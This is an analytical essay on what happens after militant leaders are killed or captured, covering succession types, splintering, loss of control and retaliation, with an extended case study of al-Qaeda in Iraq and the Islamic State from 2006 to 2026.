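# Succession, splintering and radicalization after militant leaders are removed

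## What can follow the removal of a militant leader

Researchers use the term "leadership decapitation" for killing, capturing or forcing out the head of an armed group. States do it hoping that the group will fall apart or at least fight less. Governments use a version of it against drug cartels, called the kingpin strategy. According to *The Wane of Command* (Rigterink 2020), the US government made "targeting key terrorists" the first priority of its 2018 counterterrorism strategy, and by January 2020 it had carried out more than 6,700 drone strikes worldwide, many of them on ordinary militants. Scholars disagree about whether the policy works, partly because a group that loses its leader may collapse, carry on much as before, split, or pass to someone more violent.

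Al-Qaeda faced that range of outcomes after a US airstrike in Kabul killed Ayman al-Zawahiri on 31 July 2022. He had led the organization since American forces killed its founder, Osama bin Laden, in 2011. The choice of a successor could strengthen al-Qaeda as a global brand or help unravel its network of regional affiliates, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *The Death of Ayman al-Zawahiri*. Possible heirs included Sayf al-Adl, a veteran Egyptian commander who had reportedly opposed the 9/11 attacks, and al-Zawahiri's son-in-law Abd al-Rahman al-Maghribi, who ran the group's media.

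Bacon and Grimm (2026), in *The Jihadist Movement's Leadership Deficit*, report that al-Qaeda's core has gone three years without a declared leader. Al-Adl runs it informally, probably from Iran. The affiliates have not publicly pledged allegiance to him, and a UN report of July 2025 describes growing dissent. Because the wider jihadist movement found new leaders after earlier killings, Bacon and Grimm put less weight on the airstrike than on the lack of a war that recruits can reach and on social media too crowded for one voice to stand out.

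### What the terms mean and how to observe them

Removal means the killing, capture or forced departure of a leader. Identifying removals requires deciding who counts as a leader, and officials have a reason to overstate the rank of someone they have killed. In press-based reports of drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2015, Rigterink found 137 strikes aimed at a named "leader". Stanford's Mapping Militants project, whose researchers profile groups without reference to the strikes, recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of them.

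Succession is how a group replaces its leader, whether by rule, council, family or force. Observers can track how long the group takes to announce a successor and whether its branches swear allegiance. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that when leaders plan the handover well, it becomes a routine instead of a shock and can add to the new leader's credibility. Secrecy complicates both the handover and efforts to observe it. Governments and analysts have disagreed since 2023 about who currently leads the Islamic State.

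Splintering is the division of one group into two or more that no longer obey a common leadership. The clearest sign is a declared break. Without one, researchers look for new group names and for fighting between former comrades. Rigterink used the first recorded attack by a newly named group with ties to an older one as a proxy for splintering. This measure is rough because a faction can invent a name to hide its identity, and because most of the new names in her data belonged to very small groups (the median group had carried out two attacks).

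A group radicalizes when it shifts towards indiscriminate violence, which makes no distinction between civilians and soldiers, police or officials, or towards more extreme aims. Counting attacks will not reveal such a shift. Suppose a group carries out ten attacks a month, two of them on markets, and after losing its leader carries out six, four of them on markets. Its attack count has fallen by 40 per cent, but the share aimed at civilians has risen from a fifth to two thirds. The share of attacks on civilians and the share of civilians among the victims therefore need to be read alongside the totals. Both figures usually come from collections of press reports such as the Global Terrorism Database, where an unclaimed attack enters a group's record only if journalists name the group as the perpetrator.

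### Successor selection

Removing a militant leader can worsen violence most directly by bringing in a successor who orders more of it. Whether the new leader is more or less violent than the old one depends on who the candidates are and how the group chooses among them. A more violent successor is more likely if the advocates of restraint died with the leader, or if the post goes to whoever commands the most fighters.

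None of these steps necessarily makes a group more extreme. Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership (and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting)*, expects that a group that loses the person who articulated its ideology may drift towards a more moderate line or a more extreme one. A policy change points to successor selection if it begins when the new leader takes over, which may be months after the removal, and appears across the whole group, in its statements and in attacks that it openly claims. It must also be a change that the predecessor had resisted or at least not made. If the old leader was already moving in that direction, the succession explains little.

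### Loss of control

Violence can also worsen when the new leader does not want it to. Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for cases where a principal relies on an agent to do a job, but the agent has its own interests and the principal cannot fully monitor or discipline it. In a militant group, the leaders are the principals and the fighters are the agents, and they have different things to gain from an atrocity.

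Leaders bear the political consequences of attacks on civilians. In *Why Groups Use Terrorism*, Abrahms (2015) argues that groups win concessions far more often by attacking military targets, and that killing civilians strengthens the hardliners on the other side. Jordan's public had been ambivalent about fighting the Islamic State until the group burned a captive Jordanian to death, after which Jordan bombed it heavily. Fighters have different incentives, since a reputation for brutality can bring promotion, as it can in street gangs. They also have less money and equipment, which makes a bus station a more practical target than a barracks, and less experience of how such attacks turn out. Rigterink adds that groups may recruit fighters for their appetite for violence and leaders for other qualities. She cites a study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States in which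 leaders had a lower propensity for violence than followers.

A leader keeps this difference in check by telling fighters what to do and punishing those who disobey, but both leave traces that an enemy can follow. Under drone surveillance in Pakistan, leaders stopped using communication devices, quit meetings and lost touch with their operatives for months. Rigterink gives two reasons why killing the leader weakens control further. The replacement is probably worse at the job, at least at first, since a better candidate would presumably already have held it. He has also just seen his predecessor killed after revealing too much about himself, so he has good reason to give up control for secrecy. With less control over them, fighters who wanted to attack softer targets can do so.

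The effect of weakening a leader's control depends on whether he wants more violence than his members do. If he does, weakening his control should reduce violence, and Rigterink states that the predicted effect is ambiguous for this reason. Leaders may also be less moderate than the argument assumes. Some groups attack civilians precisely to provoke a heavy-handed response, so outraging the enemy does not harm them politically.

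The best sign that leaders have lost control is an attack that nobody claims. Leaders who cannot stop an embarrassing operation can still refuse credit for it, and *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (2016) predicts that they will do so more often when operatives hit civilians than when they hit soldiers. Other signs are infighting, breakaway factions and a rise in attacks on civilians. Removing a leader should have a larger effect in groups that had strong central control, since loose networks have little control to lose. Consistent with this, Abrahms and Potter find in *Explaining Terrorism* that militant groups without centralized leadership are more prone to attack civilians. The Islamic State publicised its beheadings and explained their purpose, which suggests that they were its leaders' policy. This weakens one of Abrahms's own examples, in which he presents "Jihadi John", the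 group's masked executioner, as a low-ranking member trying to advance through atrocity.

### Outbidding

Outbidding needs at least two rivals. Removing a leader can leave factions, or neighbouring groups, competing for the same recruits, money and prestige. When one carries out a spectacular attack and gains attention, the others look timid and must match it or lose supporters, so each round raises the level that the next has to reach. This can happen even if no leader has become more extreme and every faction has full control of its fighters.

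If competition between factions for supporters drives the violence, it should rise after a split or during an open contest and ease when one side wins or the factions merge. Rival groups should also answer each other's attacks and rush to claim responsibility, sometimes for the same attack. A rise in violence among factions that do not compete for the same supporters would need another explanation. *Shaping Operations to Attack Robust Terror Networks* (2012), a mathematical study of how to dismantle networks, mentions the common expectation that splintering produces deadlier groups but does not test it. Splintering can just as well leave several weak groups that exhaust themselves fighting one another.

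### Retaliation

After its leader is killed, a group may attack for revenge. It may also attack to show its strength, since the government does not know how much capacity or resolve the group has left, and a few quick attacks can persuade it that the group still has plenty of both. Rigterink calls this second motive signalling and concedes that it is hard to tell apart from revenge, because both should produce the same pattern: attacks soon after the death, against hard targets such as soldiers, with a prompt public claim, and more of them the more prominent the dead leader was.

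Claims of responsibility distinguish retaliation from lost control, because a group that wants to show it still functions will claim its attacks. Retaliation should also fade once the group has made its point, whereas a weak successor may take a long time to regain control. Backlash resembles retaliation but is caused by civilian deaths. If the strike also killed civilians, their relatives and neighbours may join the group, and that recruitment would follow even if the leader had survived. The test for backlash is whether attacks rise after strikes that killed civilians but no leader.

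These processes can occur at the same time. Rigterink compared the evidence for them across groups in Pakistan and found the most support for loss of control and some for signalling.

### Why a group may fight less

The older, simpler expectation is that a militant group works like a single organism, so killing its leader takes away something it needs to fight. In many cases this may be right. Freeman lists strategic judgement, tactical expertise and the work of recruiting, fundraising, training and keeping allies among the things that can disappear with one person. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) finds that a group's alliances are more likely to end after it loses a leader, especially a founder. The group may also become less cohesive, because fighters who risked their lives for a particular person will not always do so for his deputy.

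A weakened group may carry out more attacks if it can no longer mount a complex assault on a base and switches to many small bombings. Attacks on soft targets also become more common in that case, as they do when leaders lose control of their fighters. Details of the attacks can distinguish the two causes. Lost capacity should bring more failures and fewer deaths per attack. If the cause is lost control, more attacks should go unclaimed, but there is no reason for them to become less competent.

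Freeman's theory of terrorist leadership is meant to predict which groups will suffer most from losing a leader. He argues that leaders can provide inspiration and operational direction. Inspiration is the charisma or vision that persuades people to make sacrifices for a common cause when each would be safer staying at home. Operational direction is control over strategy, tactics and organization. Freeman expects removal to do the most damage where the leader provides both and the least where he provides neither.

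The effect of removing a leader changes as a group ages. Followers write the founder's ideas down, and new members absorb them from texts and videos. As the group grows, the leader has to delegate to a bureaucracy or to local cells. Freeman argues that bin Laden at first provided both inspiration and operational direction, then gave up operational control while remaining an inspiration. By the time he died, in Freeman's view, he was no longer important in either role, so his death would probably have little independent effect on al-Qaeda.

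Two of Freeman's cases show how removing a leader can damage a group. Shoko Asahara, head of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, invented its doctrine and personally ordered its attacks, including the 1995 release of sarin on the Tokyo subway. After his arrest, most of what remained became a small sect that renounced violence. Abimael Guzmán of Peru's Shining Path had left daily operations to regional commanders by the time police caught him in 1992, but he was still the movement's prophet. When he called for peace talks from prison, his successor could not keep the movement from splitting.

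In Freeman's theory, removing a leader weakens a group only if the leader is important to it, but that importance is not enough. The outcome also depends on who takes over, whether the group retaliates and whether sympathisers rally to it. He presents his cases as checks on the theory's plausibility, not as proof.

### What kind of successor

In *Terror in Transition*, Bacon and Grimm (2022) classify the successors of militant leaders by what they change. They think most observers approach the question of succession badly, because personality is a poor guide to how a successor will lead. Al-Zawahiri was widely considered dull and quarrelsome throughout his career, yet he led two organizations in quite different ways.

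*What Leadership Type Will Succeed al-Qaeda's al-Zawahiri*, written for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism before al-Zawahiri's death, compares successors with a group's founder. The founder gives the group its "why" (its mission and reasons for fighting) and its "how" (its tactics and the ways it raises money and recruits people). A successor may change either one incrementally, by adapting it, or discontinuously, by upending it. The combinations give five types of successor.

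| Type | Change to the why | Change to the how | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caretaker | Incremental | Incremental | Al-Zawahiri at al-Qaeda |
| Signaler | Discontinuous | Incremental | Abu Hamza al-Muhajir and Abu Umar al-Baghdadi, Islamic State of Iraq |
| Fixer | Incremental | Discontinuous | Al-Zawahiri in his earlier period at Egyptian Islamic Jihad |
| Visionary | Discontinuous | Discontinuous | Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Islamic State |
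| Figurehead | Leader absent | Leader absent | Abu Ibrahim al-Qurayshi, Islamic State |

A figurehead holds the title but is unwilling or unable to make the key decisions, perhaps because of illness or prison. The typology in American University's *From Fixers to Figureheads* draws on more than 90 leaders of 33 religious groups, from the second Ku Klux Klan to al-Shabaab. Caretakers and fixers are the most common types of successor, with caretakers making up 32 per cent. Bacon takes this to mean that such groups are more conservative than their revolutionary aims suggest.

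That finding supports the pair's larger claim that the founder's legacy limits what a successor can change. Followers joined for a particular mission, and a leader who departs from it risks dividing them. After al-Zawahiri's death, Bacon and Grimm wrote in the Modern War Institute's *What's Next for al-Qaeda* that removing a founder can hurt a group, though less than governments hope, because the "why" and the "how" outlive him. Pressure from security forces also limits successors, since a would-be visionary who cannot safely meet anyone will find it hard to transform an organization. The founder's legacy is not an absolute limit, though. At Egyptian Islamic Jihad, al-Zawahiri first changed the group's tactics and eventually abandoned its founding mission of overthrowing the government in Cairo to join bin Laden's war on the United States.

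The typology measures how much a successor changes, but not in which direction. As a fixer, al-Zawahiri adopted suicide bombing, and more civilians died. The ICCT article suggests that a fixer who took over al-Qaeda might give up mass-casualty attacks for smaller, more frequent ones. The sample is also limited to groups that had changed leaders at least once. It leaves out any group that died with its founder, so founders' legacies are bound to look durable among the groups that remain.

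Bacon and Grimm note in Good Authority's *The Islamic State's leader died this month* that figurehead leaders are rare, but that in the known examples their deaths made way for more dynamic leaders. They suggest that governments might do better to leave a figurehead in place.

### Two errors in reading the cases

What a group does after losing its leader may have causes other than the loss. Governments go after leaders when violence is rising, so violence that keeps rising after a removal might have done so anyway. Governments also tend to use other measures at the same time. Jenna Jordan's *Leadership Decapitation* sets the tactic alongside brute force, repression, negotiation and cutting off money, and any of these could be the cause of a change that follows a removal.

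It is hard to say how much of the Shining Path's decline followed from the loss of Guzmán himself. The police who captured him also caught several of his lieutenants and seized a computer with information on 23,430 members, and they arrested some 3,600 people over the next eighteen months. Meanwhile, armed peasant communities were defeating the group in the countryside.

Rigterink addresses this by comparing strikes that killed a leader with strikes that targeted one and missed. Of the 45 strikes she studied, 15 killed the target. Since chance seems to decide most misses, the groups whose leaders survived show roughly what the other groups would have done if their leaders had survived too. Hits and misses looked alike on nearly every characteristic she checked, but hits became more likely over the years, so she had to correct for that. Most single cases offer no such comparison, so the next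 best thing is to ask what the group was already doing before the removal, and whether the signs of a particular route appear in the expected order afterwards.

The other error is to choose only the famous failures. Al-Qaeda in Iraq, which lost its leader in 2006 and later became the Islamic State, is much better known than Action Directe in France or the Real IRA, which Freeman lists among the groups that ended or became less violent after losing their leaders. Jordan's 2009 dataset, the largest that Freeman knew of, contains 298 cases of leadership targeting against 96 organizations, most of them little known. Freeman chose his own three cases by how important the leader was at the time of removal, and he did not count what happened afterwards as evidence of that importance.

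## Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State, 2006 to 2026

Critics of killing militant leaders often cite the Islamic State, though the case is shaky evidence that such killings bring worse leaders to power. American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of al-Qaeda in Iraq, in 2006 and his two successors in 2010. The next leader captured Mosul and declared himself caliph, the ruler of all Muslims. But the group was already among the most brutal in the world when Zarqawi died, and Mosul fell eight years later, after an American withdrawal and the start of a civil war in Syria.

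Al-Qaeda in Iraq and the Islamic State are the same organization under different names. It became the Islamic State of Iraq in 2006, the Islamic State of Iraq and al-Sham (ISIS) in 2013, and the Islamic State in 2014. It has had eight leaders, two of whom served together.

| Leader | In post | How he got the post | How he lost it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Musab al-Zarqawi | 2004 to June 2006 | Founder | US airstrike |
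| Abu Ayyub al-Masri | June 2006 to April 2010 | Choice of the group's council | US-Iraqi raid |
| Abu Omar al-Baghdadi | October 2006 to April 2010 | Choice of the factions that declared the Islamic State of Iraq | The same raid |
| Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi | May 2010 to October 2019 | Choice of the surviving council | Suicide during a US raid |
| Abu Ibrahim al-Qurayshi | October 2019 to February 2022 | Spokesman's announcement, days after the death | Suicide during a US raid |
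| Abu al-Hasan al-Qurayshi | March to October 2022 | Spokesman's announcement, five weeks after the death | Clash with local fighters in southern Syria |
| Abu al-Hussein al-Qurashi | November 2022 to about April 2023 | Spokesman's announcement | Disputed |
| Abu Hafs al-Qurashi | Since August 2023 | Spokesman's announcement | |

### Zarqawi and the letter from al-Qaeda

Zarqawi, a Jordanian who had spent years in prison, at first ran his own group in Iraq, which bombed the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad in August 2003. In a letter to al-Qaeda's leaders, which American forces captured early in 2004, he argued that if the jihadists hit Iraq's Shia Arab majority hard enough, Shia militias would take revenge on Sunnis, and frightened Sunnis would turn to the jihadists for protection. Later that year he swore allegiance to Osama bin Laden and became al-Qaeda's commander in Iraq.

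On 9 July 2005 Ayman al-Zawahiri, then bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Zarqawi urging restraint. The US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) obtained the letter and published it that October, with a short commentary, as *Letter from al-Zawahiri to al-Zarqawi* (2005). Zawahiri listed four goals in order: expel the Americans, found an Islamic authority in Iraq and develop it into a caliphate, carry the war to Iraq's secular neighbours, and then attack Israel. The first two needed popular support, so he advised Zarqawi, according to the *Zawahiri Letter Summary*, to consult other factions, keep the fighters united, stay on good terms with religious scholars, leave the Shia alone and limit excessive violence.

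Zawahiri thought a clash with the Shia inevitable and attacks on them justified, but most Muslims did not see it that way, and the attacks risked bringing Iran into the war. He also worried about the filmed beheading of hostages, which he said Muslims would "never find palatable" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2005). Garamone (2005), in *Al Qaeda Leader's Letter Questions Zarqawi Tactics*, took him to mean that Zarqawi should deal with the Americans first and the Shia afterwards.

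Within weeks, Jamestown Foundation's *Is al-Zawahiri's Letter to al-Zarqawi a Fake?* (2005) questioned whether the letter was real, and al-Qaeda in Iraq called it a fabrication. US officials professed the "highest confidence" in it, but the letter suited them, so their word alone is weak evidence. Better evidence came from a second captured letter to Zarqawi, written by a senior al-Qaeda figure who signed himself Atiyah and had fought in Algeria in the early 1990s. Combating Terrorism Center's *Letter Exposes New Leader* (2010) notes that Atiyah explicitly confirms that Zawahiri wrote the earlier letter.

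Atiyah was blunter than Zawahiri. By then Zarqawi's men had bombed three hotels in Amman, killing about 60 people, most of them Muslims. Atiyah told Zarqawi that such attacks, and his violence against popular Sunni leaders in Iraq, were reducing support for al-Qaeda. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, Atiyah instructed him to follow bin Laden and Zawahiri on major strategic questions, and to send a messenger to Waziristan, in Pakistan's tribal belt, so that they could reach him reliably.

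So al-Qaeda's leaders could barely communicate with Zarqawi, whom they were trying to restrain. The Independent also took Zawahiri's request for news of the insurgency as a sign that the two were not in regular contact. Zarqawi declared all-out war on the Shia in September 2005, but this may not have been defiance, since Garamone reports that the Americans intercepted Zawahiri's letter before it arrived. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of the Shia shrine at Samarra, and sectarian reprisals followed on a scale that Iraq had not yet seen.

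A US airstrike killed Zarqawi on 7 June 2006. His superiors outside the group had pressed him for restraint but could not enforce it, so the usual worry about removing a leader, that he was holding his followers back, does not fit this case. If his death had any direct effect on the group's extremism, one would expect it to have been moderating.

### A state without territory, 2006 to 2010

The group's council took five days to name a successor, Abu Ayyub al-Masri, also called Abu Hamza al-Muhajir. He was an Egyptian who had belonged to Zawahiri's old organization, Egyptian Islamic Jihad, and on paper he was closer to al-Qaeda's core than Zarqawi had been.

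Al-Masri's main innovation was political. In October 2006 his group and several smaller factions declared an Islamic State of Iraq under Abu Omar al-Baghdadi, an Iraqi and former policeman. Al-Masri swore allegiance to him and became minister of war. Bacon and Grimm class the two men as signalers because of this change of mission. The declaration was hardly a break with Zarqawi, who had been working towards a state himself. Zawahiri had also recommended a state, but only after the Americans had left, and he later complained that nobody had consulted al-Qaeda's leadership before the declaration.

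Other Sunni insurgents resented taking orders from a state that governed almost nothing, and some fought it. In July 2007 a US military spokesman said that the state's emir, Abu Omar, was a fictional character voiced by an actor.

Violence in Iraq rose after Zarqawi's death and then dropped steeply. But the rise had begun with the Samarra bombing, more than three months before the airstrike that killed him, and Shia militias did much of the killing. Iraq Body Count, which counts reported civilian deaths caused by all sides, recorded roughly 29,000 in 2006, 26,000 in 2007, 10,000 in 2008 and 4,000 in 2010. Al-Masri's men could still commit mass murder, as when truck bombs killed several hundred members of the Yazidi minority in August 2007.

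The fall has a better-documented cause. Sunni tribes in the western province of Anbar had fought al-Qaeda in Iraq on and off since 2005, and in September 2006 a group of sheikhs in Ramadi allied themselves with US forces. Their movement, the Sunni Awakening, spread to other provinces until the US was paying around 100,000 men to serve as local guards. Meanwhile the US sent some 30,000 extra troops in the "surge" of 2007. The timing is consistent with Zarqawi's death having encouraged the sheikhs, but their grievances dated from his time in charge. His men had murdered tribal leaders and encroached on their smuggling income, and Atiyah had warned him a year earlier about alienating Sunnis.

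### "34 out of the top 42"

On 18 April 2010 a joint raid killed al-Masri and Abu Omar. The group confirmed both deaths that month, and UPI (2010) reported that Vice President Joe Biden had called them a "potentially devastating blow". On 4 June General Ray Odierno, the American commander in Iraq, told reporters that in about 90 days US and Iraqi forces had captured or killed 34 of the group's top 42 leaders, or 81 per cent. The Daily Beast's *U.S.: 80% of Al Qaeda Leaders Removed* (2010) rounded this to 80 per cent.

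It is hard to know what positions the 42 held. The Long War Journal (2010) published a dated list of 14 losses since January, including commanders for Mosul, Baghdad and Anbar, a financial official, and the man who brought in foreign fighters through Syria. One of the 14 led a different group, Ansar al-Islam, and three were lost in January, before Odierno's 90 days began. The list therefore names at most ten of the 34, and outsiders cannot judge how senior the others were. Rigterink found that officials in Pakistan often overstated the rank of their targets, which is a reason for some caution here.

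The group had still been damaged. Early in 2010 the security forces had penetrated its headquarters in Mosul and caught financiers, planners and recruiters, as well as lawyers who steered released detainees into the organization. Odierno said that the group had lost contact with al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan and Afghanistan. He also expected it to regenerate, and MPR News' *US general* (2010) reported that he thought it would be a problem for years. He predicted that it would turn from the Iraqi security forces, which had become harder to hit, to soft targets such as civilians. Such a shift would be a sign of lost capacity and would not require the leaders' aims to change.

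Whether violence was falling then depended on the measure used. Odierno called the figures for the first five months of 2010 the lowest on record, and Asharq Al-Awsat quoted him as saying that every statistic was going in the right direction. A post titled *Odierno* on an anti-war news site countered that civilian deaths had risen for three consecutive months while the leaders were being removed. Both can be true if violence rose that spring during a longer decline. Iraq had also held a bitterly contested election that March, so three months of figures cannot isolate the effect of the raids.

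There are no good headcounts for 2010. In November 2011 an American military spokesman put the network at 800 to 1,000 people, including its media and finance staff, and John Brennan, then director of the CIA, said in 2015 that it had been down to "700 or so" while US forces were still in Iraq. In September 2014 the CIA estimated that the group had 20,000 to 31,500 fighters in Iraq and Syria. That estimate is not quite comparable with the earlier figures because it covers a second country and includes many conscripts and opportunists, but the group had still grown at least twentyfold.

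Odierno also had doubts about the replacements. "We're not even sure if there's actually people behind those names," he told reporters. One of the leaders the group had announced the month before was Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi.

### Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi and the break with al-Qaeda

Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was an Iraqi from Samarra who had a doctorate in Quranic studies and claimed descent from the Prophet's tribe, the Quraysh, as many jurists require of a caliph. The Americans had held him for most of 2004 at Camp Bucca, a detention centre in southern Iraq. Accounts of his selection depend on leaks and defectors. In the most widely repeated one, Haji Bakr, a former colonel in Saddam Hussein's army, got him the job by consulting the surviving council members one at a time and letting each believe that the others had agreed. Bin Laden had no say in the choice, and in a letter that US forces later recovered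 from his house in Pakistan, he asked a deputy to find out who the new leaders in Iraq were.

Baghdadi rebuilt the group through prison breaks, assassinations and car bombs. In July 2012 he announced a year-long campaign, "Breaking the Walls", which ended with an assault on Abu Ghraib prison that freed at least 500 inmates. He also expanded into Syria, where an uprising against President Bashar al-Assad had begun in March 2011. In August 2011 he sent a small group across the border under a Syrian commander, Abu Muhammad al-Jolani, who founded Jabhat al-Nusra, the Nusra Front. Nusra kept its origins secret, cooperated with other rebels and became one of the strongest forces in the war.

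To regain control of Nusra, Baghdadi announced on 9 April 2013 that it was an extension of his own group and that the two had merged as the Islamic State of Iraq and al-Sham (ISIS). Jolani refused the merger a day later and swore allegiance directly to Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader. In May Zawahiri ordered Baghdadi to dissolve the new entity and confine himself to Iraq, left Syria to Nusra, and confirmed each man in his post for a year. Baghdadi publicly rejected the ruling. Many of Nusra's fighters, especially foreigners, joined him, and by January 2014 ISIS was at war with most of the other Syrian rebels. Early in February al-Qaeda declared that it had no connection with ISIS. Three weeks later a suicide bomber killed Abu Khalid al-Suri, whom Zawahiri had appointed to settle the dispute.

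The two sides disagreed about whether Baghdadi's group answered to al-Qaeda. His supporters argued that al-Qaeda in Iraq had ceased to exist in 2006, when it dissolved itself into a state, and that a state does not answer to an organization. Zawahiri replied by publishing details of correspondence in which the Iraqi leaders had treated al-Qaeda as their superior. They also disagreed about method, as al-Qaeda and its Iraqi branch had in 2005, and Zawahiri again asked an Iraqi commander to court Muslim opinion. Stratfor's *The Al-Zawahiri Letter and the Coming Jihadist Fracture* (2005) appeared more than eight years before the break.

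The killing of bin Laden may have done more than any other leader's removal to cause this split. The alliance ended within three years, which fits what Blair and colleagues found about groups that lose a founder. Bin Laden had a stature among jihadists that Zawahiri lacked, and Baghdadi might have hesitated to defy him. But Zarqawi had acted independently while bin Laden was alive, and so had al-Masri, an old associate of Zawahiri's, when he declared a state. By 2013 Baghdadi also had money, recruits and territory, which his predecessors had never had, so he needed al-Qaeda much less.

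Splintering also produced one faction that became less radical. Its leader, Jolani, broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, absorbed or defeated rival rebels, and led the offensive that overthrew Assad in December 2024. He now governs Syria under his own name, Ahmed al-Sharaa, and Islamic State cells attack his government.

### Why the group grew

ISIS took the Iraqi city of Fallujah in January 2014 and Mosul that June. On 29 June it declared Baghdadi caliph. At its greatest extent it ruled about 110,000 square kilometres and nearly eight million people. It massacred Shia prisoners by the hundred and enslaved Yazidi women. If removing al-Masri and Abu Omar had caused this by bringing a more violent successor to power, violence should have started rising when Baghdadi took over. But Iraq Body Count's totals barely changed at first, with roughly 4,000 civilian deaths in both 2010 and 2011 and 4,600 in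 2012. They then doubled to nearly 10,000 in 2013 and doubled again in 2014. Other events in those years better explain the delay.

The timing of the group's return closely matches events in Iraqi politics. In the election of March 2010 a coalition with strong Sunni support won two more seats than the list of the Shia prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, yet Maliki stayed in office. His government gave jobs to fewer than half of the Awakening fighters it had promised to employ. In December 2011 it ordered the arrest of the Sunni vice-president, and a year later it detained the bodyguards of the Sunni finance minister, which set off mass protests in Sunni provinces. Troops killed dozens of people at a protest camp in Hawija in April 2013. When the police cleared the camp in Ramadi that December, local tribesmen revolted, and ISIS fighters were in Fallujah within days. Sunnis who had helped drive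 the group out in 2007 had little reason to do so again.

The last American troops left in December 2011, the day before the warrant for the vice-president was issued. There had been 88,000 in Iraq when Odierno gave his figures. Their departure ended much of the intelligence work and raiding that had made those figures possible, and it removed a mediator between Maliki and the Sunnis. It is difficult to say how much this mattered on its own. Violence stayed fairly flat for the first year after the withdrawal, and it is not clear that a small remaining force could have restrained Maliki, who had been excluding Sunni politicians while tens of thousands of Americans were in the country.

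In neighboring Syria, the group gained a sanctuary, weapons, oil and tens of thousands of foreign volunteers that it could not have obtained in Iraq. It held the Syrian city of Raqqa before it held Mosul. The Syrian war did not result from any choice of leader in Baghdad or Mosul, though Baghdadi was quick to exploit it.

The explanations based on prison networks and former officers are harder to separate from the effects of removing leaders. Camp Bucca held jihadists, ex-soldiers and petty criminals together for months, so arrests, which accounted for many of the 34 leaders Odierno reported removed, helped the network recruit. The Breaking the Walls campaign then returned experienced men to it. Officers of the old army, which the US occupation authority had disbanded in 2003, brought intelligence and planning skills that the group used effectively in 2014. Some analysts conclude that the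 2010 raids gave Saddam's former colonels control of the organization by killing the Egyptian al-Masri and reducing the number of veteran leaders. Others reply that the former officers had joined years earlier, several of them under Zarqawi, and were committed jihadists by 2010. Haji Bakr's role that year partly supports the first view, but he was already on the council, so the raids probably led to his promotion without changing the council's beliefs.

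Baghdadi may well have been a more capable leader than the men he replaced. In 2007 the group's own chief judge had complained to al-Qaeda about al-Masri's leadership, and al-Masri might well have wasted the opportunities that came in 2013. If so, the 2010 raid did harm by making way for a more capable successor, which is the risk behind Bacon and Grimm's advice to leave an ineffective figurehead in place. The group's aims and its readiness to kill civilians predated him. This is a guess, since we can't know how the group would have fared had al-Masri survived, but conditions in Syria and Iraq would have favoured it under almost any leader.

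### Caliphs without faces

The caliphate lost its land while Baghdadi was still alive. An international coalition and its partners on the ground retook Mosul in July 2017, Raqqa that October and the group's last Syrian village in March 2019. Baghdadi blew himself up seven months later, when American commandos cornered him in a tunnel in north-western Syria.

His first three successors lasted 27 months, seven months and about five months. Abu Ibrahim, an Iraqi, issued no video or audio message as caliph, and he too set off a bomb when US forces reached his house. Local fighters in Daraa province killed Abu al-Hasan, apparently without knowing who he was. Turkey said that its agents had killed Abu al-Hussein, while the Islamic State blamed the group that Jolani then led. On 3 August 2023 a spokesman announced Abu Hafs as the next caliph. According to *The Faceless Caliph*, a 2026 blog post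 by wajeehlion, the group quoted medieval scholars to justify obeying a man nobody had seen, and some researchers took this as a sign of dissent in the ranks.

Abu Hafs is the latest caliph in that account, and his real name is still in dispute. wajeehlion claims strong agreement that he is Abdulqadir Mumin, the founder of the Somali branch, who would be the first caliph with no claim to Quraysh descent. The post is a weak source, and it wrongly credits coalition forces with killing all of his recent predecessors. According to Axadle's *UN Security Council says Puntland State offensive has sharply weakened Islamic State*, UN monitors describe Mumin as the leader of the Somali branch and count him among its 150 to 250 members. Another early candidate was Abu Khadija, an Iraqi who died in March 2025. The UN's *Thirty-sixth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025)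 lists him as the deputy leader and describes his death as a "major setback". If he was the caliph, the group must have hidden the vacancy ever since, though it has concealed earlier deaths only for weeks or months.

Power has moved towards the Islamic State's branches abroad, which it calls provinces. The General Directorate of Provinces coordinates them and passes money between them. Its head, Abu Bakr al-Mainuki, was also the group's deputy leader when he died in May 2026. Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team*, a digest of the UN's findings up to June 2026, describes a group weakened by such losses and by sustained military pressure, while the jihadist threat as a whole grew in the Sahel and South Asia. Massoud (2026), in *ISIS remains serious threat despite years of global counterterrorism, UN warns*, reports from a UN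 briefing in August that the group's senior leadership is disrupted and relies on resilient regional affiliates. The branches in West Africa and Khorasan, the group's name for the region around Afghanistan, now affect its overall level of violence much more than a caliph who stays out of sight does.

None of these successions produced a more violent centre. Max Abrahms generally warns that killing leaders frees their followers to attack civilians, but he makes an exception for this group in Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022). He calls it "maximally extreme" and argues that because its leaders favour mass-casualty attacks on civilians, killing them removes no restraint and carries little strategic risk. He also expects the supply of capable candidates to shrink and the survivors to hesitate to accept promotion. The quality of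 the later caliphs supports this. He says less about what happens when command passes to distant branches that no longer depend on the centre.

Somalia helps show how much the leader matters, because the Islamic State's branch there appears to have shrunk sharply without losing its leader. In 2025 the American commander for Africa put the branch at 1,200 to 1,500 fighters. By 2026 the UN estimate was 150 to 250, after a ground offensive by the Puntland regional government, with US air support, killed more than 900. Mumin and his deputy both survived. The two estimates come from different bodies, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of this size. The group's collapse in Iraq and Syria between 2017 and 2019 also happened without the loss of its leader.

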